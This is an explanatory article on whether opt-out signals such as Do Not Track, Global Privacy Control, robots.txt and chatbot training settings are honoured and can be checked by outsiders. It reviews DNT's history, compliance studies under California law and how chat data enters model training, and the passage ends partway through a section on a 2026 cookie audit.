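# Data opt-outs from Do Not Track to AI training: are they honoured, and can outsiders check?

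## What is an opt-out signal, and what does honouring it involve?

An opt-out signal is a machine-readable or account-level statement that a person or website owner does not want others to use their data in a given way. The web has had one since 1994, when Martijn Koster defined a file in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Browser makers later added settings for opting out of tracking by advertisers, and AI developers now offer settings meant to keep users' conversations out of model training.

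All of these signals are requests, and none of them physically stops a company from taking or using data. Their value therefore depends on what the recipient does, and much of that happens on computers that users, website owners and researchers cannot inspect.

### Four signals

When a browser requests a web page, it sends the site a few lines of text about the request, called headers. Do Not Track (DNT) is one of these headers. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on web tracking, dates the proposal to 2009 and its first adoption, by Firefox, to 2011. When a user switches the setting on, the browser sends `DNT: 1` with each request, meaning that the user prefers not to have that request tracked. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, defines tracking in its last document on the header, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*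 (2019), as collecting data about a user's activity across several contexts and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where it arose. Under this definition, an advertising network that follows a shop's customers to a news site and then a medical site is tracking them, but a shop that remembers its own customers' orders is not.

Global Privacy Control (GPC), which dates from 2020, is also a header, `Sec-GPC: 1`. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) gives it a narrower meaning, as a request not to sell a person's data, share it with third parties, or use it for advertising that targets people across sites. W3C designed it to work alongside privacy laws that make such requests enforceable, which several US states now have. The header deliberately has only one valid value, because programmers had tended to check earlier headers for an exact match, and their code would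 have missed anything longer.

Website owners have robots.txt, the file that Koster devised. It addresses crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically for search engines and, more recently, for AI developers. Two lines are enough to turn one away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

OpenAI uses the crawler GPTBot to gather pages that may be used to train its models. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, is the current standard for robots.txt files. It describes their contents as rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and that are "not a form of access authorization". A site that needs to block access has to use a separate measure, such as a password.

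Chatbot users opt out of training by turning off a switch in their account. In ChatGPT the switch is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* it is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The company that receives this opt-out signal also designed it and wrote the terms that define what it means. No standards body has defined it.

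### From sending to stored copies

Honouring a signal takes several steps, and an outsider's view gets worse with almost every one of them.

Sending the signal is the easy part to check. Browsers have built-in tools that show outgoing headers, anyone can read a site's robots.txt, and users can look at their own account settings.

Confirming *receipt* takes a little inference. A header is part of the request for a page, so a server that returns the page has almost certainly received the header. A crawler has to fetch robots.txt from the site, and the site's own logs record whether it did. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses of its crawlers, so a site owner can confirm that a visitor using the name GPTBot is genuine. A crawler that gives a false name, or none, still leaves a visit in the log, but the owner may not be able to tell whose it was. Under the standard from Koster and colleagues,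 a crawler that finds no robots.txt may fetch anything, but one that meets a server error must treat the entire site as off limits.

*Interpretation* is the recipient's decision about what the signal means, which outsiders can see only if the recipient declares it. The DNT standard gave sites one-letter replies for declaring it, including N for "not tracking", T for "tracking" and D for "disregarding DNT". W3C treated these replies as claims by the site and did not specify what a site had to do to comply. Under GPC, sites can make a similar declaration in a small public file named gpc.json. W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026) counted more than 385,000 websites declaring compliance this way in August 2026. The file carries no information about individual requests, and W3C states that it is not meant to show whether the site abides by the signal from the browser reading it.

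*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) distinguishes between understanding a preference and applying it. A recipient whose software does not recognise the format will not know about the preference, and one that does understand it still "has a choice whether to follow". The document is a draft that does not yet have the agreement of its working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

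*Collection* means obtaining data, and outsiders can often observe it. A researcher can load a page with the signal off and again with it on, then compare which other companies' servers the browser contacts. This test misses data that a website passes to its partners from its own server, because that transfer doesn't appear in the browser's traffic. It also can't establish collection as W3C defines it, which requires that a party still control the data once the exchange is over. The traffic shows only that the data was sent, and a tracker could in principle discard a request marked `DNT: 1` a moment after receiving it.

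*Use* is whatever happens to the data afterwards; W3C counts any processing beyond storing it or merely forwarding it. Outsiders usually cannot see this at all. The difference is plain in a sample robots.txt file from Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, another IETF draft:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

This site allows crawlers to fetch every page but disallows AI training. Its log would contain the same entries whether or not a developer obeyed the last line. The problem already arises without the new syntax. A site can block GPTBot but admit OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's separate crawler for search. OpenAI then holds the pages legitimately, and only its internal procedures keep them out of a training set.

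Chatbots are the extreme case, because their training opt-outs restrict only how data is used. The operator's servers must receive a message before the chatbot can answer it, so collection happens whatever the user has chosen. The methods that researchers developed for catching web trackers therefore have little to detect. Vekaria and colleagues reviewed 255 papers, but their survey covers only how companies collect data, not how they use it. They list as an open problem whether anyone can verify limits on the purposes data is used for without trusting the company that collected it. The IETF group writing the AI vocabulary will not solve this either, because its charter, as reproduced in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training.

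*Stored copies* are the data that the company already had when the signal arrived, including backups and datasets it had already compiled. `DNT: 1` applies to a single request and does not affect a profile built last year. AI developers differ in how they treat stored chats. The commitment in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers new conversations, and switching the setting off does not delete old ones. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic also promises to leave previously stored chats out of future training runs. Users can see a chat disappear from their history, but they cannot tell from this whether copies remain elsewhere.

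An investigator may find that even the company kept no record of how its site treated a particular visit. Loading one web page can take dozens of requests, each with its own GPC header, and W3C concedes that it would be impractical to run a full opt-out procedure with an audit trail for every request.

### Four ways an opt-out can fail

People tend to say that a company "ignored" an opt-out in at least four different situations, all of which end with their data where they did not want it. The situations differ in how much the company is to blame and in what they imply about its future conduct.

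An *ignored request* is one that the recipient never agreed to follow. For example, Google openly states in *Turn "Do Not Track" on or off*, a help page for its Chrome browser, that most websites, including Google's, do not change their behaviour when they receive a DNT request. Users may reasonably resent this, but Google has not broken a promise to them.

*Narrow scope* means that a company follows the opt-out signal exactly as its terms define it, but those terms cover less than the user had in mind. They contain scope exceptions, which are uses of data allowed even after the user has opted out. For instance, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if an opted-out user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one of the replies. Someone who has read the terms can predict this, but most people have not read them.

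A *deliberate breach* occurs when a company has promised to leave data out and its staff knowingly put the data in.

In a *mistaken breach*, an organisation fails to honour an opt-out without intending to. MacRumors' *iOS 15.4 Beta 2 Fixes Bug That Caused Some iPhones to Record* (2022) reported that a fault in iOS 15 had uploaded recordings of some people's interactions with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, after they had opted out of sharing them. Apple acknowledged the fault and switched sharing off again for many affected users. Such breaches can happen because opt-outs depend on software, and a setting that fails to reach one of many databases is a common kind of bug.

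Deliberate and mistaken breaches look the same from outside. Vekaria and colleagues cite several studies in which websites' behaviour did not match their own privacy policies. Such measurements show the mismatch, but finding out what anyone at the company knew takes internal documents or testimony.

How much DNT's history can teach us about AI developers depends on these distinctions. Most websites never promised to obey DNT. Libert (2018), in *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection*, searched the privacy policies of more than 200,000 websites for the phrase "do not track". Only 7% mentioned the signal, and in a random sample of those, most said that the site disregards it. Libert also read the policies of 25 prominent companies that collect data through other people's websites, and none offered unqualified support. A site can comply without announcing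 it, so the 7% reflects what sites promise rather than what they do. Still, DNT failed mainly in that sites ignored requests they had never agreed to honour.

AI developers are in a different position. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they will not train on new chats from a user who has opted out, subject to their exceptions. A developer that did so anyway would be breaking its commitment, whether deliberately or by mistake. The DNT record contains few examples of such breaches, so it is little help in estimating how often they happen. The wording for websites is softer. OpenAI writes that blocking GPTBot "indicates" that a site's content should not be used for training, which explains what the signal means without promising that OpenAI will follow it.

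### How a conversation can enter a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts those numbers, usually in three stages.

In pretraining the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, much of it from the web. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. The training program compares them with the actual text and works out, for every parameter, which way to nudge it so that the right continuation would have been a little more probable. The simplest form of the rule is

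new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

where the gradient measures how the error on the current batch of text changes as each parameter changes. The program repeats this a vast number of times.

Fine-tuning keeps adjusting the model in the same way, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, typically good answers to questions and instructions. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses, people or other programs rate them, and the adjustments make the model more likely to write responses that earn higher ratings. Often a second model, the reward model, learns from human ratings and then rates the responses itself.

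User conversations can enter at any of these stages. A developer can add them to the pretraining text or select good exchanges as fine-tuning examples. It can also keep only a user's question, have the model answer it many times, and reward the best answers. A thumbs-down can help train the reward model. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists data from users among its sources, and OpenAI writes that further training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT. Neither company specifies the stage on those pages.

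Whether a use of data counts as training can depend on the stage. Keller and Thomson define AI training as using material to modify the learned parameters of a generative model, and they exclude models that only classify, rank or score. Read literally, this would leave out reward models, even though they are used to train the chatbot, and the filters that companies train to detect harmful messages. A user who says "don't train on my chats" probably means to rule out training these models too.

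Deleting a conversation from storage does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. Anthropic says models do not store text "like a database", so there is normally no entry to look up and erase. A model can memorise some passages well enough to repeat them, but even these are spread across many parameters. During training, the program averages the conversation's influence with that of everything else in its batch and makes one small change to a huge number of parameters. Each later change starts from the values left by the one before. Subtracting the conversation's contribution months later would not restore the model that would have existed without it, because every later change would also have been slightly different.

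The reliable way to remove a conversation from a trained model is to go back to a version saved before the conversation was used and repeat the training without it. This is very expensive for a large model, and researchers are still working on cheaper approximations. That is presumably why, after a user opts out, Anthropic leaves their earlier data in models that have finished training and in training runs that have already begun. An advertiser, by contrast, can delete a profile and stop using it the same day. If a user takes a few weeks to find the training opt-out, their conversations may already have become a lasting part of a model.

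## Why did Do Not Track fail?

By the end of 2012 every major browser offered Do Not Track, but most websites ignored it, and most still did when browsers began to remove it in 2019. The most likely reasons are that companies earned money from tracking, no enforced law required them to stop when a user asked, and the advertising industry lost nothing when talks on a voluntary standard broke down. People also blame a long argument over what "tracking" means and a dispute over one of Microsoft's default settings. Both probably slowed the talks, but neither fits the dates as well as the first three reasons do.

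### From proposal to removal

Do Not Track was proposed as a list before it was a header. In 2007 several consumer groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to compile a Do Not Track list of the internet domains that advertisers used for tracking. In July 2009 two researchers, Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm, built a working version of the header as a Firefox add-on. The header needed no list and no registration by advertisers, but each recipient could decide how to respond to it.

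The FTC called for a Do Not Track system in a privacy report in December 2010. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that joined the later talks, says the idea was being discussed as an alternative to regulation. Firefox and Internet Explorer shipped the Do Not Track header in March 2011, the same month that Mayer, Narayanan and Stamm (2011) published the first formal specification, *Do Not Track*, as a draft for the IETF. Safari and Chrome had followed by the end of 2012, but according to EFF, websites did not change their behaviour.

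In September 2011 W3C set up a working group of publishers, advertising companies, browser makers and privacy advocates. The group had to agree on the signal's technical format and, much harder, on what a website should do when it received the signal. Mike O'Neill, an outside expert in the group, recalled in a comment under W3C's 2018 article *Do Not Track and the GDPR* that work took off after a White House meeting. He said President Obama had called on the industry to find a way for people to accept or refuse tracking, with legislation to follow if it did not. Browsers added the signal, but websites mostly ignored it and Congress never passed the legislation.

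The talks ran into trouble at the end of May 2012, when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` by default. It later included this in the "Express" settings that people could accept when they installed Windows 8. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the main trade body for online advertising, had told the US government that it would honour a browser signal, but only if users switched it on themselves. Advertising companies said Microsoft had broken the deal.

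Some engineers agreed with them. In September Roy Fielding, an editor of the DNT standard, added code to make Apache, a widely used web server program, ignore DNT requests from Internet Explorer 10. Fielding argued that the signal protects nobody unless recipients believe a real person chose it. Apache's developers disabled the code a month later.

The DAA left the working group in 2013. The group continued without it, and by April 2016 had advanced both the technical format and the compliance rules to "Candidate Recommendation", the stage at which W3C invites companies to build and test a standard. Few companies did. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, explaining in its notice that "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

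Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari in March 2019, saying that trackers could use the setting for fingerprinting, which means recognising a browser by its particular combination of settings. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in version 135, released on 4 February 2025, and now recommends Global Privacy Control instead.

### What a site's reply was worth

Sites could send the standard's one-letter replies in the `Tk` header or publish them in a file at a fixed address, `/.well-known/dnt/`. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) set the rules behind these replies and allowed more than a user might expect.

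A site that the user chose to visit could still collect and use data about that visit, provided it did not pass the data to outside companies. Outside companies, such as advertising networks, could still collect data for four purposes: limiting how often someone saw the same advertisement, billing and auditing, security, and debugging. A network that did this had to reply T, for tracking, even if it complied fully, and could add letters to show which purposes applied. A company that disregarded the signal had to reply D and list its reasons in its privacy policy.

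An advertising network could reply T and give security as the purpose. The rules allowed it to place a cookie with a unique identifier in the browser if it needed one to catch fraud. A researcher could see the cookie, but could not tell whether the network used it only against fraud or also to build a profile for advertisers. EFF supported the technical format but opposed the compliance rules, arguing that such loopholes would let unscrupulous companies continue wholesale tracking while appearing to support DNT.

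*Web Tracking* (2015), a survey of tracking techniques, correctly observed that nobody had a technical or legal means of enforcing a Do Not Track request. But US regulators could have acted against a company that replied falsely to one, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers. It is doubtful that they would have, given what had happened with an earlier standard.

That standard was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002. It let websites describe their privacy practices in code and send a short version, written in three- and four-letter tokens, with each cookie. Internet Explorer versions 6 to 8 read these tokens. By default, the browser rejected a third-party cookie (one set by a company other than the site being visited) if it came with no tokens, or with tokens indicating that the company collected identifiable data without offering a choice.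 Websites therefore had a strong reason to send tokens the browser would accept, and the browser could not check whether they were true.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), a Carnegie Mellon University study, collected these short policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a policy, and 21 of those policies had errors. The study also found errors in the policies of 134 sites that held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company.

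These counts are a minimum, because the researchers' software looked only for faults visible in the tokens themselves, such as invalid codes, missing information and contradictions. It did not compare the policies with what the sites did, so it would have missed a false policy whose tokens were valid, complete and consistent.

Many of the faults look like simple mistakes, such as `TIA` where the site meant `TAI`. Others are hard to explain as mistakes, because thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that people had recommended as a way around Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Of the invalid policies, 98% got their cookies past the browser's default settings. Leaving tokens out could also help a site, because under P3P a site that listed no categories of data was in effect declaring that it collected none. Leon and colleagues noted that the FTC had taken action over deceptive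 privacy policies written in English, but never over a machine-readable one.

Browsers did not reward sites for a good reply to the Do Not Track signal or penalise them for a bad one, so sites gained nothing by replying, and few did.

### How widely sites ignored the signal

The best figures on what sites promised come from Libert's October 2017 data. About 8% of the privacy policies contained the words "do not track", though some did not mean the signal ("we do not track users"). Of the 7% that discussed the signal, 77% said the site did not honour it and 23%, or roughly 1.6% of all the policies, clearly committed to honouring it. One Arkansas government website mentioned that the FTC had endorsed DNT, then said the site did not support it.

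Companies that collect data through other people's websites matter more, because they can follow a person from site to site. Only nine of the 25 that Libert examined mentioned DNT. Only two, OpenX and Lotame, supported it even partially, and each was present on fewer than 6% of the million most popular sites, while Google was on 83%. Twitter had been the largest company to respect the signal, but it had recently stopped.

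Ruohonen and Leppänen (2018), in *Whose Hands Are in the Finnish Cookie Jar?*, visited 206 popular Finnish websites in April 2017 and saved every long-lived cookie, then repeated the visits with DNT switched on. Some sites set fewer third-party cookies the second time and others set more, but overall the setting made no noteworthy difference.

Counting cookies is a fairly blunt test. Advertising space on many pages goes to whichever company wins an automatic auction as the page loads, so two visits can produce different cookies for reasons unrelated to DNT. A cookie may also be harmless. When DNT was on, some sites stored the value "DNT2" in a cookie belonging to the data company eXelate, which may only have recorded that the user had opted out. But the count did not drop when DNT was on, as it should have if the big trackers had generally stopped assigning identifiers to people who asked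 them not to.

A few trackers, among them BlueKai and Media6Degrees, did seem to respond to the header in its first year. They remained exceptions.

Do Not Track (DNT) failed even though many people used it. Spread Privacy's *The "Do Not Track" Setting Doesn't Stop You from Being Tracked* reported that 23% of 503 American adults surveyed in November 2018 said they had deliberately turned DNT on in their desktop browser. DuckDuckGo, which ran the survey, markets itself on privacy and had an interest in the result. Even if the true share was half the reported figure, many millions of people were sending a request that almost nobody acted on.

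### False promises and honest refusals

During the DNT talks, US regulators penalised a large company for making a false statement about its tracking.

Apple's Safari browser blocked third-party cookies by default, with some exceptions. In February 2012, Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and co-author of the first DNT specification, showed in Web Policy's *Safari Trackers* that Google and three other advertising companies were getting around the block. Google's method worked roughly as follows.

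1. A Google advertisement loaded an invisible frame, a small page within the page, which checked whether the user was logged in to Google.
2. In other browsers, Google's server then set a cookie in the ordinary way. To Safari it sent a blank form instead, with a script that submitted the form immediately, without any action by the user.
3. Safari accepted cookies in response to a submitted form, so it now accepted one from doubleclick.net, Google's advertising domain.
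4. Safari also let any domain that already had a cookie set further ones. Google's main advertising cookie, which contained a unique identifier, could then go in.

Mayer established that the form was meant for Safari by sending Google's server 400 different browser identifications and comparing the responses. A second check indicated that Google was also using the data it collected. After some browsing on the *New York Times* website in Safari, Google's advertising preferences page showed a list of inferred interests. KQED reported that advertisements on 22 of the top 100 websites had installed Google's tracking code on a test computer.

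Google might have avoided a penalty for this if it had not told Safari users in writing that they didn't need to do anything to opt out. It said the browser's default setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing". An October 2011 FTC order from an earlier privacy case also barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over their data. In August 2012 the FTC announced that Google would pay $22.5 million, then the agency's largest penalty for breaking one of its orders. Google admitted no liability, and one of the five commissioners dissented for that reason. A federal court approved the settlement in November, and the FTC called the result "a clear victory for consumers and privacy".

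It is less clear how deliberate the breach was. The code that treated Safari differently can hardly have been an accident, and Mayer called the circumvention intentional. But Google had written it to place a short-lived cookie for personalising advertisements with social features. According to the FTC, that cookie then allowed the main tracking cookie to be placed too. Someone at Google may have intended this, or nobody may have thought through the consequences.

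Google had made no comparable promise about DNT. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from the Safari case that openly ignoring a signal creates much less legal risk than promising to honour it.

California's AB 370, a 2013 amendment to the state's online privacy law, did little to change that calculation. Wide Angle, a web analytics company, explains that the law requires website operators to say how they respond to DNT signals but does not require them to respond in any particular way. A site could comply by saying that it ignored them. Even the disclosure requirement seems to have had a limited effect, since few of the policies in Libert's sample discussed the signal four years later. Many of those sites may have fallen outside the law, however.

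In Germany, LinkedIn stated on its website that it did not respond to DNT signals, and vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, sued. The Berlin Regional Court ruled largely in the federation's favour. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object to the processing of their data "by automated means using technical specifications", and the court held that a DNT signal counts as such an objection. It therefore found LinkedIn's statement misleading, because the statement suggested that the signal had no legal significance.

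Press reports muddled the date and effect of this ruling. TechRadar's *Do-Not-Track is back on track* dated it to 30 October 2023 and reported that LinkedIn could no longer ignore users' requests. Baycloud's *Do Not Track still matters, in Europe as well as the US* gives the date of judgment as 24 August 2023 (file number 16 O 420/19) and describes the ruling as not yet final.

The order, quoted in Brandt's *"Do-Not-Track" is not dead*, forbids LinkedIn from *telling* consumers that it does not treat the signal as an effective objection. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, the court did not order LinkedIn to obey the signal. It also rejected a related claim on procedural grounds. LinkedIn said it would appeal.

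California law requires LinkedIn to disclose what it does with DNT signals, but the German court found its disclosure unlawful. Honouring the signal would have satisfied both the law and the court. The court's reasoning has limits, because the right to object applies mainly when a company justifies its processing by its own "legitimate interests", and it does not replace the separate European requirement to get consent before placing most cookies. By the time of the judgment, W3C had given up on the standard and Safari no longer sent the signal.

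### Weighing the explanations

The dispute over the meaning of "tracking" was substantive. *Tracking the Trackers* (Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, 2011) pointed out that the advertising industry's existing opt-out programmes only required DAA members to stop showing people advertisements based on tracking, and allowed them to continue tracking. By contrast, FTC staff had written that consumers should have a choice about the collection of data for targeted advertising, in a passage quoted in a 2013 memorandum to the W3C group.

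In July 2011, Stanford researchers tested members of the Network Advertising Initiative, another industry body with an opt-out, and found tracking content from 64 of the 75, according to the law firm Hunton. Consumer Watchdog reported that 33 of those 64 left their tracking cookies in place after a user had opted out. The initiative's director, Charles Curran, replied that the study blurred the distinction between targeted advertising and tracking. These companies had kept their word if opting out meant only an end to targeted advertising, as the industry defined it, but not if it meant an end to tracking, as most users would assume.

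However, the missing definition can't explain much of what happened later. W3C had written a definition and detailed rules by 2015, and companies still didn't adopt them. Anyone who found those rules too lax could turn to the stricter policy that EFF published in August 2015. Its partners included the publisher Medium and the search engine DuckDuckGo. One advertising company, Adzerk, announced its support that autumn, but the large trackers did not support it. Companies also didn't need a finished standard to honour DNT, since Twitter had done so for years without one.

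The dates also make it hard to blame DNT's failure on Internet Explorer 10, which turned the signal on by default. Websites were already ignoring DNT in 2011, a year before Microsoft announced the default. Microsoft dropped it in April 2015, which removed the industry's stated objection, but widespread adoption did not follow. In late 2017, Lotame still said in its policy that it would honour the signal from any browser except Internet Explorer.

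I would not dismiss the dispute entirely, because the objection had some merit.

A signal that software sends by default is weak evidence of what the user wants, and the working group stalled in the months after Microsoft's announcement. The default also gave advertisers more revenue to lose by cooperating. They can afford to honour an opt-out that only a small minority seek out, but one switched on with Windows could have covered a large part of their audience.

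The dispute over Do Not Track (DNT) was partly about advertising revenue. So was the argument over definitions, because the industry's preferred meaning let companies keep collecting data. How much money DNT would have cost them is uncertain, but they had a financial incentive to keep tracking throughout. That incentive explains why so few volunteered to honour the signal, whichever specification or browser default was current.

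Advertisers may have negotiated over Do Not Track only while they feared that refusing would lead to a law. The industry joined negotiations in 2010 and 2011, when regulation seemed possible. It withdrew in 2013, Congress did not act, and tracking continued to grow. This sequence is circumstantial evidence of advertisers' motives.

O'Neill, whose company makes browser software based on DNT, described the resulting deadlock in the comments on the W3C article. Websites ignored the signal because no regulator enforced it. Regulators would not enforce it because it was not a finished standard. W3C did not finish the standard because browsers had not built all of its features, and browser makers saw no point in building them for websites that ignored the signal.

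Do Not Track would probably have needed both a law requiring companies to honour it and a regulator willing to enforce that law. European rules already required consent for most tracking cookies, but O'Neill thought companies had largely ignored those too, perhaps because the penalties were too small to justify the expense of prosecuting and the rules did not reach American firms.

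## Are web opt-outs honoured when the law requires it?

Legal force greatly changed what companies promise about opt-out signals but had a smaller effect on what they do. In 2022 about one in eight of the sites researchers tested honoured Global Privacy Control (GPC), and by 2024 a little under half of those they could test did. Advertising cookies often remain even on sites whose operators say they comply. Some of these failures are plainly software faults, but outsiders can't easily tell how many.

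### Where the signal has legal force

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, gives residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. In January 2023, an amendment extended this right to "sharing", which means passing on data for advertising based on people's activity across different sites, whether or not anyone pays for the data. Businesses must treat a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal as a valid request to opt out of both.

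The law covers for-profit companies that operate in California and meet one of several tests, such as annual revenue of at least $25 million or handling the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households. It allows collection by default, so a shop that receives GPC can still legally record a visitor's purchases for its own use.

Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counted ten states that would require websites to honour GPC or a similar signal before the end of 2025. They include California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Texas. Delaware and Oregon followed on 1 January 2026.

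On the same day, California began requiring businesses to show visitors whether they have processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". Under the first draft of the state's earlier regulations, in 2022, a business "should" display the result, but the final version of those regulations changed the word to "may".

A notice that a website has ignored a visitor's opt-out signal works better in the middle of the page than in the footer. Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, sent 775 Californians to a mock online furniture shop, where some of them saw such a notice. When it blocked the middle of the page, 38% of participants recognised that the shop sold their data. When it was a line of text in the footer, 18% did, which was not significantly different from showing no notice. Notices that the shop had honoured the signal made no significant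 difference to what people believed.

Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo support GPC, but Chrome users have needed an extension to send it. California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027. That should greatly increase the number of people who send one, and so the advertising revenue at stake.

The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. Websites would have to accept automated signals that give or refuse a person's consent, and makers of the main browsers would have to provide them. The proposal exempts media companies, which carry a lot of advertising, and its requirements would take effect only some years after adoption.

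### The test with the signal off and on

Researchers test GPC by loading each site from a Californian internet address with the signal off and then on.

Among other things, they compare the privacy string, a short code in which a site records a visitor's choice for its advertising partners to read. The US Privacy String has four characters. In `1YNN`, the 1 is the format version, the Y means the site has told the visitor about its data practices, and the first N means the visitor has not opted out. (The last character concerns an industry contract.) If the site honours GPC, the string should change to `1YYN` when the browser sends the signal.

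Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, ran this test on 11,708 sites in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. Their crawler loaded each site, read its strings, switched GPC on, reloaded the page and read them again. It checked three strings (the US Privacy String, its newer and more complicated replacement, the Global Privacy Platform (GPP) String, and a cookie from the consent-software company OneTrust) as well as the gpc.json file. A site passed only if all of these that it used showed an opt-out. The researchers checked the crawler by hand on 100 sites and found no mistakes in how it read the three strings.

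The share of sites that passed was 44% in the first crawl, 43% in the second and 45% in the third. Most of the others failed completely. In April 2024, 45% of sites showed no opt-out anywhere.

These percentages leave out most of the sample. In April the crawler found 9,760 sites with trackers used to buy or collect personal data, but only 3,566 of them (37%) used any of the four indicators. The others may have ignored GPC or handled it in a way the test could not detect. Hausladen and colleagues were also unsure which sites the law covered. They estimated from traffic figures that it applied to between 47% and 62% of the sites with such trackers, although a company that has installed a Californian privacy string presumably thinks the law applies to it.

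Charatan and Birrell's crawls show the change over time better. They tested the 25,000 most popular sites 13 times between November 2022 and November 2023, using the US Privacy String. In November 2022, 235 sites changed their string to show an opt-out when GPC was on. Two months later, just after the amended law took effect, 715 did, and by November 2023, 814 did. The number of sites whose string still showed no opt-out with GPC on fell from 1,173 to 778 over the year. Counting only these two groups, the share that honoured the signal rose from 17% to 51%.

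The timing strongly suggests that the law caused the change, though fear of penalties may not have been the only reason. The amendment also allowed companies that honoured automated signals to omit the "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link from their home pages. The number of sites that accepted GPC but had no such link rose from 23 to 340. People whose browsers could not send GPC had no easy way to opt out on those sites.

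Charatan and Birrell saw no further jump in July 2023, when they say enforcement began. We can learn little from this about whether enforcement matters, because a court had postponed enforcement of the new regulations. Hausladen and colleagues say it began on 29 March 2024.

Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* that only 12% of 464 sites respected GPC in 2022, which supports the upward trend. Their sample differed from those in later studies, so the size of the rise is approximate.

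Manual opt-outs, which the same law requires, are sometimes missing or don't work. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) found that by July 2023, 349 of 496 sites that the law probably covered (70%) had an opt-out link. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) tested the whole procedure on 330 sites, and nearly 30% of the requests failed.

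Websites honour GPC much less often where the law has less reach. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), a study of American banks' websites, found that 64 of roughly 2,070 honoured the signal. Federal financial privacy law governs much of the data banks hold, and California's law exempts that data.

A correct privacy string shows that a site has passed on the user's opt-out, but the advertising companies that receive it still have to act on it. An audit by Aziz and Wilson, cited in the study discussed next, found that 90% of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out status that sites made available to them.

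### What advertising cookies add

Cookies are more direct evidence of tracking. In *PrivAudit*, Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) crawled 998 sites from California in mid-2025, of which the CCPA covered 602. They visited each site with several browser settings and sorted the cookies by purpose. On covered sites, turning on GPC reduced the number of targeting cookies, the kind advertisers use, by 55%.

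At first sight, the law had nothing to do with this reduction, which was 56% even on sites the law didn't cover. DNT, which no American law required sites to honour, also reduced targeting cookies, by 34% on covered sites and 44% on the others.

Dawoud and colleagues conclude from this that websites still respect DNT, but there is reason to doubt it. Blocking third-party cookies in the browser produced almost the same reductions as DNT, 28% and 41%, yet only about 4% of the cookies in the study belonged to a third-party domain. The crawl with no privacy settings seems to have picked up extra cookies for some unrelated reason, which would exaggerate the effect of every setting compared with it.

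If so, DNT is a better baseline than sending no signal. The comparison is clearest for targeting cookies that involve another company, usually one whose script set the cookie.

| Reduction in third-party targeting cookies | DNT on | GPC on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites the CCPA covers | 8% | 41% | 33 points |
| Other sites | 23% | 34% | 11 points |

By this measure, GPC's additional effect was about three times as large where companies had a legal duty. The study was not designed for this comparison, and covered sites tend to be larger and more commercial, so the difference is suggestive at best. Even on covered sites, well over half of these cookies remained despite the signal. An ordinary ad blocker removed 87% of them.

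Dawoud and colleagues also compared sites' behaviour with their privacy policies. They found 110 covered sites that claimed to honour GPC but set targeting cookies both with and without it. On 43 of these (39%), the signal did not reduce targeting cookies, so the sites did not visibly keep their promise. The 39% somewhat overstates the failure rate among sites that made the promise, because it excludes those where GPC removed every targeting cookie.

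A cookie with a unique identifier shows that a user can still be tracked after opting out, but it does not prove that a company broke the law. The CCPA restricts selling and sharing data, and a site can set a cookie without doing either. The site can also let a contractor handle data, for instance to count visitors, provided that the contractor does not use the data for its own advertising. The absence of cookies does not prove compliance either, because fingerprinting and transfers between servers do not need them.

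### The webXray audit

In March 2026 webXray, a privacy analysis company, applied the cookie test to the advertising companies. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it scanned each of 7,634 popular sites twice from a Californian home internet address, using an unmodified copy of Chrome. With GPC on, 55% of the sites still set advertising cookies.

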